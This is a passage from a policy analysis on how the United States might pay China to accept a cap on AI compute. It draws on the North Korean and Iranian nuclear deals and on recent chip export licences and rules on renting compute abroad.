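The Agreed Framework froze specific facilities, and North Korea looked for fissile material elsewhere. A freeze on chips in declared Chinese data centres would similarly leave China able to use undeclared sites, rent compute abroad, or develop better algorithms. Negotiators would have to name these routes in the text and say which ones count towards the quota. Relying on a reference to an earlier declaration would invite a dispute over what the agreement covers, like the one in 2002.

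The agreement would also need to specify what happens when inspectors find a breach. If the only remedy is to stop all payments, a dispute about rented chips could end the freeze on a million others. Tying each payment to a separate obligation would let the United States respond to one violation without losing the other commitments it had paid for.

### Capacity kept for a restart

North Korea restarted its small reactor within about two months of KEDO's decision to stop the oil shipments. A company could switch an intact data centre back on much faster, perhaps in days. Such a quick restart is bad for the cap, because a freeze that can end in a week gives little warning, but it also gives the recipient some protection against a payer that stops paying.

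In the invented example, the cap is worth 25 to the United States and the inducement costs it 8. If China could undo the whole benefit by restarting its chips, the United States would save 8 but lose 25 by stopping payment, so it should keep paying. If China had instead destroyed so many chips that it could undo only a fifth of the benefit, the United States would save 8 and lose only 5, and it would be tempted to stop.

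Destroying chips therefore makes the cap more secure but the payment less secure. The 1994 agreement tried to solve this problem by linking the dismantling of North Korea's old reactors to the completion of the new ones. China could likewise scrap its surplus chips in stages as payments arrive and keep the rest in sealed storage. This only works if the payments come; in North Korea, construction of the new reactors fell behind schedule and the dismantling of the old ones never began.

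### How China differs from North Korea

North Korea was poor and had recently lost its Soviet subsidies. A KEDO consultant estimated that the promised oil equalled 45% of the country's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996, and a famine in those years may have killed as many as 2.5 million people. When a tanker was late, North Korea had few options between complaining and threatening to restart its reactor. China could answer a missed payment with tariffs or export restrictions. That threat should make the United States more likely to deliver than it was with North Korea.

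A compute cap would also limit both sides. In 1994 the United States accepted no restrictions on its own reactors or weapons in exchange for the freeze, so when it fell behind on its deliveries, it risked only North Korea's response. Under a compute cap, China would give up chips partly in return for American restraint, and it would still benefit from that restraint if a payment was late.

A freeze would cost China far more than it cost North Korea. Satellite photographs showed no power lines to carry electricity from the small Yongbyon reactor, so North Korea's economy lost little when the reactor shut down. Chinese data centres serve paying customers, and their owners would press Beijing for compensation from the first day.

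China's chip industry could reverse the commitment problem, leaving the United States unsure whether China would keep to the terms. North Korea never completed its large reactors, but Chinese factories could keep improving their methods on whatever chips the agreement allowed. China's position outside the agreement might then rise, say from 40 to 50, instead of falling to 35, and the package worth 45 would no longer be enough.

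## Relief that can be withdrawn: the Iran nuclear deal

A government that doubts its rival's good faith will want to offer an inducement it can take back. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed the states granting relief to restore United Nations sanctions even if Russia and China objected. Less than three years later, the United States left the deal while Iran was complying, and Iran had no comparable way to respond.

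*Conditional* relief continues only while the recipient keeps its side of the bargain. *Reversible* relief can be withdrawn quickly and easily by the state granting it, whatever the recipient has done. Most sanctions relief is both, but relief can be one without the other. Money held in a jointly controlled account and released on an inspector's report is conditional, but the state that provided it can't withdraw it at will. The US can revoke a Treasury licence to buy Iranian oil even if Iran does everything it promised. A recipient that intends to comply has little reason to mind conditions but good reason to mind reversibility.

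### The stages of the deal

Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief from the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany were also parties. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons.

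The order of events comes from *Annex V*, as published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The dates are in the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* and Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

| Stage | Iran | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015 | Endorses the deal and prepares for inspections | Sends a resolution to the Security Council |
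| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Starts to cut back its programme | Prepares EU regulations and US waivers that will take effect at the next stage |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Passes inspection of the agreed cuts | The EU ends its main economic and financial sanctions, the US stops penalising foreign firms, and seven UN resolutions end |
| Transition Day, October 2023 | Seeks ratification of wider inspection rights | The EU ends its remaining nuclear sanctions, and the US seeks laws to end its own |
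| Termination Day, October 2025 | | The UN resolution expires, and the EU removes its last measures |

To reach Implementation Day, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also took out the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, and filled it with concrete. For 15 years it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material.

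This sequence was much better for the recipient than the one North Korea got in 1994. Iran received its largest reward six months after the agreement, on the day inspectors confirmed its cuts, because American and European officials had already done the legal work. But Iran still had to make its physical changes first, and until 2023 the United States promised only waivers, which lapse unless the president renews them. Even then, its obligation was only to "seek" legislation that would make the relief permanent.

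### How snapback works

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the Council had simply ended its sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to bring them back. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on *continuing* the relief. Security Council Report (2025), from an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the procedure:

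1. A party that believes another is guilty of "significant non-performance" takes the complaint to the deal's Joint Commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If the dispute remains, the party notifies the Security Council. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any member can propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. The Council votes. Any permanent member can veto the resolution.
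5. If no such resolution passes before the 30 days run out, the old sanctions return.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* notes that a permanent member still in the deal could propose continued relief and then veto its own proposal. A single Western government could therefore restore the sanctions about 65 days after its first complaint, even if every other member objected.

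Iran could also file complaints, but any that reached the Council would lead to the same vote, so using snapback would have brought sanctions back on Iran itself. Its real remedy was to stop complying. The JCPOA recorded that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as "grounds to cease performing its commitments".

### The American exit and Iran's response

On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would stop providing sanctions relief. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. Trump objected to the deal the Obama administration had negotiated because its limits would expire and it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups elsewhere. These were serious criticisms, but none involved a breach by Iran.

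Two years later the United States tried to use snapback anyway. In a letter to the UN Security Council, *S/2020/822* (2020), it described the JCPOA as a "non-binding political arrangement" and argued that leaving it had not affected American rights under the resolution. Nearly all the other members rejected the argument, but the letter is still useful evidence of how little legal weight the US government gives its own promises of this kind.

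Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to replace the lost business. They set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade without dollars, but it did almost nothing before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran then moved away from the deal in steps:

| Date | Iran's enrichment |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile passes 300 kilograms; enrichment reaches about 4.5% |
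| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% |

IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the final amount could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% is a short technical step. The figure may be out of date, because the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

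Stopping compliance gave Iran something to bargain with, but it was a slow and dangerous remedy. Iran kept complying for a year after the United States, the main provider of sanctions relief, left the deal, and its later breaches gave the Europeans grounds for snapback, the restoration of UN sanctions.

### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany invoked it on 28 August by notifying the Security Council. On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the relief, so the measure failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay until 18 April 2026 (text in Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September.

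Iran's Mission to the UN called the European move baseless and said the three governments had skipped the deal's dispute process. The three governments answered that they had started that process in January 2020. The Europeans have the better case on the text, because the resolution lets a party act on what it *believes* to be significant non-performance. On 18 October Iran told the UN that it would carry out none of its remaining commitments, Iran International reported.

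Russia and China say that snapback never happened and that the whole resolution has expired. The Europeans and like-minded members say that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia's representative told colleagues not to "parrot assertions" that anyone had invoked snapback, according to a United Nations transcript.

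The dispute has made the restored sanctions hard to enforce. It delayed the appointment of the Council's committee leaders for eight months in 2026, the longest such delay in the Council's history (The National, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). In September the committee on Iran still had no chair and no panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). China's refusal mattered more than the missing chair, because China had been buying most of Iran's exported oil.

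Snapback also did not get the inspectors back in. In November 2025, when the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### A licence that lasted sixteen days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the war and give them 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. According to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would allow oil sales at once and end all sanctions under a final deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) noted that the immediate relief was again a waiver.

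The Treasury issued the oil licence on 21 June and revoked it on 7 July, after Iranian attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz led to American air strikes. Companies had ten days to finish transactions they had already started. They had to put any money they owed a sanctioned party into a blocked American account, so an Iranian seller could deliver its oil without being paid. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* explains that the Treasury can revoke such a licence at any time and without notice.

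Washington regarded the revocation as a response to Iranian attacks, so the conditional relief worked roughly as the payer intended. But the licence had also been weak while it lasted. It excluded dealings with the Revolutionary Guards, a military force deeply involved in Iran's oil trade, and the State Department apparently issued no matching waivers. Both US parties complained that Iran was getting relief before it had made nuclear concessions, according to Al-Monitor's *US revokes Iran oil waiver after Hormuz attacks* (2026). A renewed naval blockade on 13 July removed the last American concession, according to ABC News' *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran* (2026).

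Since then the two governments have been deadlocked, largely over who acts first. In early November an Iranian official said Iran would discuss its nuclear proposal only after the United States had met seven demands (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026)). Iran also offered to shorten the first exchange, over reopening the strait, to two days. Trump had rejected its terms by 21 November, according to The Levant Files' *Iran Keeps Diplomatic Offer Alive as Trump Rejects Terms* (2026).

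A two-day exchange makes sense between governments that distrust each other, because neither has to wait long after delivering, but it only suits acts that can be completed in two days. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, a position its security chief repeated on 11 November, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Sending it abroad would be the hardest of Iran's concessions to reverse, while everything Washington has given so far has been easy to cancel.

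### Why companies stayed away

Even before 2018, Iran got less from the JCPOA than the list of cancelled sanctions suggests. Its oil exports roughly doubled, but large investments mostly failed to arrive. Iran Air ordered 180 passenger jets from Airbus and Boeing and received three.

The scope of the relief was part of the reason. The United States lifted sanctions aimed at foreigners, as a footnote in *Annex V* specifies, but kept most of the prohibitions on its own companies and banks. Many international payments pass through American banks. European lenders also remembered that BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions.

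The remaining reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year for ten years, and that each year there is a chance $h$ that sanctions return and the earnings stop for good. The expected earnings are

$$20\sum_{t=1}^{10}(1-h)^t \text{ million dollars}.$$

| Yearly chance that sanctions return | Expected earnings | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | Yes |
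| 10% | $117 million | Barely |
| 20% | $71 million | No |

If the risk that relief will be withdrawn is 20% a year, a trader who buys a cargo of oil and sells it within two months faces a risk of under 4%. So the oil trade can recover while factories and aircraft deals do not, even if the payer keeps all its promises.

The same would apply to chips. A Chinese developer can use licensed Nvidia chips for this year's model without much worry, but abandoning a domestic chip project because licences are available would mean relying on American policy for ten years. China might therefore value revocable chip sales well below their market price, and American negotiators would be wrong to count them at full price in a package.

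### Which compute inducements the payer can take back

Inducements for a compute quota vary widely in how easily the United States could withdraw them. The table starts with the easiest.

| Inducement | Time needed to withdraw it | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to data centres | Minutes to days | Models it has already trained |
| Export licences | Days | Chips already delivered |
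| Tariff cuts | Days to months | Profits already earned |
| Chips in Chinese hands | No recall; they lose value over years | The chips |
| Know-how | No recall | All of it, and it can spread |

The options in the first few rows appeal most to a nervous payer and least to a nervous recipient. A data centre's operator can cut off remote access with a command, but this cannot undo training that has finished, so it stops only future use.

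Delivered chips become less useful mainly because newer ones overtake them. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a chip has a quarter of its relative value left after five. But an agreement that limited chip production might also slow the arrival of better chips, so delivered ones would hold their value for longer. A payer that counted on normal depreciation would then underestimate how much leverage it lost by delivering them. Locks that disable a chip unless someone renews its licence could make deliveries reversible, although Beijing is unlikely to want the United States to be able to shut down chips in its data centres.

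Know-how is the hardest payment to withdraw. An engineer who has learned how to raise a chip factory's yield can't unlearn it when a treaty collapses. That makes know-how a very credible payment, since no later president can cancel it, but it also means that China could leave the treaty and keep the knowledge.

None of these is ideal for both sides. The United States wants to stop paying if China cheats, and China wants to be paid if it complies. Payments that are easy to withdraw could be stopped even while China complies, whereas China would keep an irreversible gift even if it cheated. Both can get what they want only if someone other than the payer decides whether China has cheated.

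### A staged bargain with two remedies

In one such arrangement, with invented quantities, China has 1.2 million H100-equivalents and accepts a quota of 1 million. The United States stops adding to its own stock and offers quarterly payments and lower tariffs.

- **First three months.** Both countries declare their chips and admit inspectors. The United States puts a year's payments into a joint account and passes the tariff cut, to take effect on the inspectors' first favourable report.
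- **First year of compliance.** China moves 50,000 chips into sealed storage each quarter. On each favourable report the account pays China, and the United States refills it.
- **Second year.** China scraps 50,000 sealed chips a quarter, on the same terms. The account always holds four payments.

If the inspectors find a Chinese breach, the next payment stops, and the tariffs return after 90 days unless China corrects the problem. If the United States misses a deposit or raises a tariff, China continues to receive payments from the money already in the account and may unseal 50,000 chips for each missed quarter. Nobody needs to investigate whether the United States has complied, because tariff rates and bank deposits are easy to check.

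False accusations are a bigger problem. The United States could falsely claim a breach to save money, or China could hide a real breach and call the accusation false. The disputed payment should stay in the account while a panel considers the claim, so that the United States can't get the money back just by accusing China.

If the panel deadlocks, the default decides the outcome, as it did with snapback. Under Resolution 2231, that default favoured the payers. In a compute deal, a deadlock could reverse the last quarter's exchange for both sides, so that the United States recovers one payment and China unseals one batch of chips. If China had already scrapped the batch, it would keep the payment.

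A Security Council vote would not work as the trigger for either remedy, because the United States and China both have vetoes and the rest of the Council could hardly make either of them comply.

### If the United States leaves anyway

Suppose a new American president withdraws 28 months after the quota takes effect, even though every report has been favourable. The JCPOA lasted about that long between Implementation Day and the American exit. In the earlier example with invented numbers, China values the full package at 45, no deal at 40, and being abandoned after losing that time at 35.

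Let $A$ be what the account pays China if the United States walks out. China then accepts if

$$45p + (35 + A)(1-p) \ge 40.$$

| Payout on an American exit, $A$ | Lowest acceptable chance of delivery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 5 | any |

With a payout worth 5, an unjustified exit leaves China no worse off than if it had never signed. A deposit would also cost a government that plans to leave much more than one that means to stay, which would lose only some interest. An offer to fill the account would therefore give Beijing some evidence of American intentions. The obstacle is again Congress, which would have to vote for the money before seeing any Chinese compliance.

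The bargain is weaker if the payer does more than stop paying. In 2018 the United States also threatened foreign companies that continued to trade with Iran. It could similarly press Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers to cut off China's chip industry, and a year's payments held in an account would not cover that loss. China could unseal whatever chips remained in storage, but the United States would resume building from a stock ten times larger. The payout would have to grow with the damage an exit could do, which is hardest to estimate when AI is advancing fast.

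The account also has to be held in some country. In September 2023, $6 billion of Iranian oil money was moved from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, the United States and Qatar agreed to hold the money back. China would presumably refuse an account that Washington could easily block, and Washington would presumably refuse one in Beijing. Dividing the deposit among banks in several countries would at least limit how much either government could seize.

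## Relief from controls on chips and rented compute

Relief from export controls would avoid a fight in Congress over money, because the president can ease the controls without an appropriation and Chinese companies would pay for the chips themselves. But a compute quota limits the same chips, so a careless offer would restore the compute China had just agreed to give up.

### What a million chips do to the ratio

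Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China accepts a quota of 2 million, a ratio of 5 to 1. As a reward, the United States lets China buy another million.

| What happens | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| China adds a million newly made chips | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 1 |
| China adds a million chips that American buyers would have had | 9 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
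| China buys a million and scraps a million of its own | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |

If the million chips come on top of the quota, China's real quota is 3 million, so the sale has the same effect as writing a larger quota into the treaty. If the chips count towards the quota, China's total stays at 2 million. The sale can then work as a payment, because China gets better or cheaper chips than it can make itself, but no additional compute.

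In general, selling $m$ chips to a country that already has $C$ lowers the ratio by the fraction

$$\frac{m}{C+m}.$$

The smaller the quota China accepts, the more a given chip sale reduces the ratio. If China has 2 million chips, selling it 1 million more cuts the ratio by a third, whereas if it has 10 million, the same sale cuts the ratio by only 9%. This makes chips an awkward form of compensation, because China would also want the most compensation for the smallest quota.

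To restore the 5 to 1 ratio after the sale, the United States would need 5 million more chips of its own. At $30,000 each, it would spend $150 billion on hardware to offset a $30 billion sale.

In an in-between case, suppose China's quota is 2 million but export controls have held it to 1.5 million, making the actual US-to-China ratio 6.7 to 1. Letting China import the missing 500,000 would bring the ratio down to the agreed 5 to 1. American officials who had counted on the controls to keep China below its quota would call this erosion. China would have the stronger argument, since it signed for 2 million, but the United States should settle the point before it signs.

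### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip in 2023 to comply with American export limits. It is weak at training models but good at running them. Washington restricted the chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. *Back to the Future*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that officials disagreed about the reason for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. If Lutnick was right, Washington has already used relief from chip controls as a payment.

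In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, so there was little revenue to share.

In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip, and 50% more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data). They also report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s.

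The terms followed in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips, and it now promised to consider each application if the exporter met certain conditions:

- The chip falls below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, which the H200 and AMD's MI325X both do.
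- China receives no more than half as many units of the product as customers in the United States.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory tests each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists any remote users in China and several other countries.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing rule requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This inducement is unusual because the United States earns money by granting it. The only drawback for the United States is that it erodes the export controls.

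The volume limit permits more than it appears to. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that it could allow as many as 2 million sales. In the example where the United States has 10 million chips and China has 2 million, if all new chips were of the licensed kind and the United States added 10 million while China added 5 million, the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 2.9:1. Further purchases in the same proportion would push it towards 2:1. The real ratio would fall more slowly, because American companies now mostly buy newer chips.

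### Licences that China did not use

The US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China over six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China. If the licensed chips were about as fast as those, they would have raised China's stock by 80% and cut a 10 to 1 ratio to about 5.5 to 1.

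Most of the Nvidia H200s that the US licensed for sale to China never arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August Beijing began to let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each.

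Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. At $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with sales of $2.4 billion unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales. The chips can be held in Hong Kong because American export law treats it as part of China, so the licences cover it, while Beijing's restrictions apply to the mainland.

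The North Korean and Iranian agreements raised doubts about whether the state offering compensation would deliver it. With the H200, the United States granted the export licences, but Beijing kept the chips out. Chinese companies wanted them, while Beijing, which would have to sign any compute agreement, wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips. An American negotiator who estimated the value of chip relief from the companies' orders would therefore badly misjudge its value to Beijing.

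### The November rule on rented compute

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that renting out computing power was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and legally rent them to a company in Beijing that could not buy them itself. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that the bureau's new rule greatly restricts such rentals but still allows some.

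The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls the chips but not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would need about 38 days to do a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in the Scher draft treaty. The bureau evidently wanted to stop large training projects without restricting small customers.

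The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule combines data centres that share workloads. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later switched to Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

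Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned data centres there are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance.

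Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how much Chinese developers had come to rely on renting chips. In early November it was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips through European neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). In the week of the new rule it dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to two sources who spoke to The Information (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At the October price of $2.74 an hour, $150 million would rent about 6,200 H100s for a year, roughly eight times the threshold.

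The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm, but it gave up a large contract within days, which suggests the rule had an effect well before the February deadline.

The rule gives negotiators something new to offer. Before November, permission to rent American chips abroad was worth nothing to China because its companies didn't need it. But Beijing may see the offer as merely restoring a freedom that Chinese companies had until a few weeks ago.

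### Rhodium's two paths to 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how loose and strict controls would affect the compute gap. On the transactional path, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. On the strict path, Washington enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The estimates for 2030 also depend on how well China's own chip factories do.

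| Path | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is. Its ratios are therefore lower than a comparison of national stocks would give, and they are not directly comparable with the 10 to 1 estimate for April 2026. Rhodium projects a gap of 6 to 1 in 2027 without the strict measures, and enforcing them would double that gap.

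With weak Chinese production, China would have 20 units of compute for every 100 American units in 2030 on the transactional path and about 6 on the strict path. With strong production, it would have 33 and 20. If the American stock is the same on both paths, relief adds about 14 units when Chinese production is weak and 13 when it is strong.

Relief therefore reduces the United States' lead by about the same amount whether or not Chinese factories succeed. It more than triples China's compute if the factories do badly, but increases it by only two thirds if they do well. Because relief is worth less to China as its factories improve, the United States should offer it early or not at all.

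Neither path includes a quota, so China could keep everything it gained. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It also argues that neither policy makes sense until Washington stops smuggling and regulates renting. A quota would have the same problem, because China would have little reason to make concessions for licensed compute if it could buy or rent unlicensed compute.

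### Dependence against the lead

People who favour selling chips argue that sales keep China dependent. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a mature set of programming tools that most AI developers know, and Huawei's equivalent is much harder to use. Chinese developers who stay with Nvidia also deprive Huawei of customers. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips sooner.

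Anthropic and many other supporters of strict controls reply that the sales give up the lead at the worst possible time. They expect AI to build its successors without human help soon, which could give the country with more compute a permanent advantage.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Dependence creates leverage slowly, as Huawei loses customers and engineers build on American tools, while the extra compute helps China as soon as it is installed. If self-improving AI gives the leader a decisive advantage within a few years, leverage that takes ten years to develop is worth very little. If progress stays gradual, the case for selling is stronger.

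In 2025, Rhodium Group identified a further weakness in the dependence argument. If the United States allows exports of better chips each time Huawei improves, China can get better American chips by helping Huawei. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's products now and still prepare for Washington to cut them off. Huawei was working on software to run programs written for CUDA on its own chips, which would make it easier to switch away from Nvidia.

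The record since then mostly supports Rhodium. The United States offered a better chip than anything China made, and Beijing limited imports. Supporters of sales could fairly answer that Beijing would have little reason to do so unless dependence were a real danger. But a strategy of making China dependent works only if China buys, and it has mostly declined.

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a compromise in which the United States sells only chips that match China's best widely available ones, in limited numbers. This would reduce erosion, but it would also leave China little reason to want the chips beyond the shortage of its own.

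If imported chips count towards China's quota, each one takes the place of a chip that a Chinese factory could have supplied. The objection that sales add to China's compute would no longer apply, and the sales would weaken Huawei. Beijing has been trying to prevent that, so American negotiators should worry that the form of chip relief that suits the United States best is probably the one China would value least.

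### Replacing Chinese chips with imported ones

The simplest form of relief within a quota is an exchange in which China imports H200s and gives up the same amount of its own computing power. By Phillips-Robins and Tan's figures, a million H200s would replace about 1.3 million Huawei 910Cs. China would have fewer chips to house and could use Nvidia's software.

Inspectors would have to see the old chips scrapped or sealed, or the state could keep them alongside the new ones. The treaty would also need to measure more than processing power. The speed of running a large model often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data (its memory bandwidth) than on how fast it can calculate, and the H200 has 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. A million H200s equal 1.32 million 910Cs in processing power but have about 14% more total memory bandwidth, so an exchange that held processing power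 constant would still add some capacity to run large models. The January rule already sets separate limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, and a treaty could do the same.

This exchange would require China to destroy the products of an industry it is spending heavily to build. China might accept the exchange for a few hundred thousand chips that its factories could not supply soon anyway, but probably not for its whole stock.

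### Metered renting inside the quota

Renting offers a better fit. Under this arrangement, China's quota would cover the chips it owns plus whatever its companies rent abroad. If it owned 1.5 million H100-equivalents out of a quota of 2 million, its companies could rent the other 500,000, which is

$$500{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \approx 4.4\ \text{billion chip-hours a year}.$$

Data centres would report the hours that Chinese customers used, adjusted for chip speed, and an inspectorate would subtract them from the balance. Whenever China added a chip at home, its rental allowance would shrink by one chip. If the rented chips were in the United States, the same hours would have to come off the American total to avoid counting them twice.

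A yearly allowance is not enough on its own, because Chinese companies could save all 4.4 billion hours for one month and use 6 million chips at once, three times China's entire quota. The treaty would also have to limit the number of chips in use at any moment.

Some of the paperwork already exists. Applicants for H200 licences have to list remote users, and under the November rule overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The main gaps are small customers and front companies. A hundred unconnected data centres could each rent just under 760 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence, about 76,000 in total, and a treaty would need to count these chips. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers,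 of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist on 23 November.

Undeclared chips inside China would be harder to meter. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips within China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, but a meter at a foreign data centre would not count any of them.

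Beijing may find renting easier to accept than imports. When it let companies take H200s in August, it wanted most of each allowance kept outside the mainland, so it seems to object less to Chinese companies using American chips than to American chips filling Chinese data centres. Renting would leave the home market to Huawei. But the operator could cut off a customer within minutes and might see some of its work, so Chinese military users would presumably stay away, which the United States would welcome.

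Permission to rent compute is also worth much less than having the rent paid. Renting 500,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each, with the chips busy 80% of the time, costs $9.6 billion a year. If Chinese companies pay this themselves, they gain only the difference between what the compute is worth to them and what it costs. If the United States pays for them, the offer becomes far more generous, but Congress would have to fund it.

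### What self-reliance leaves to rent

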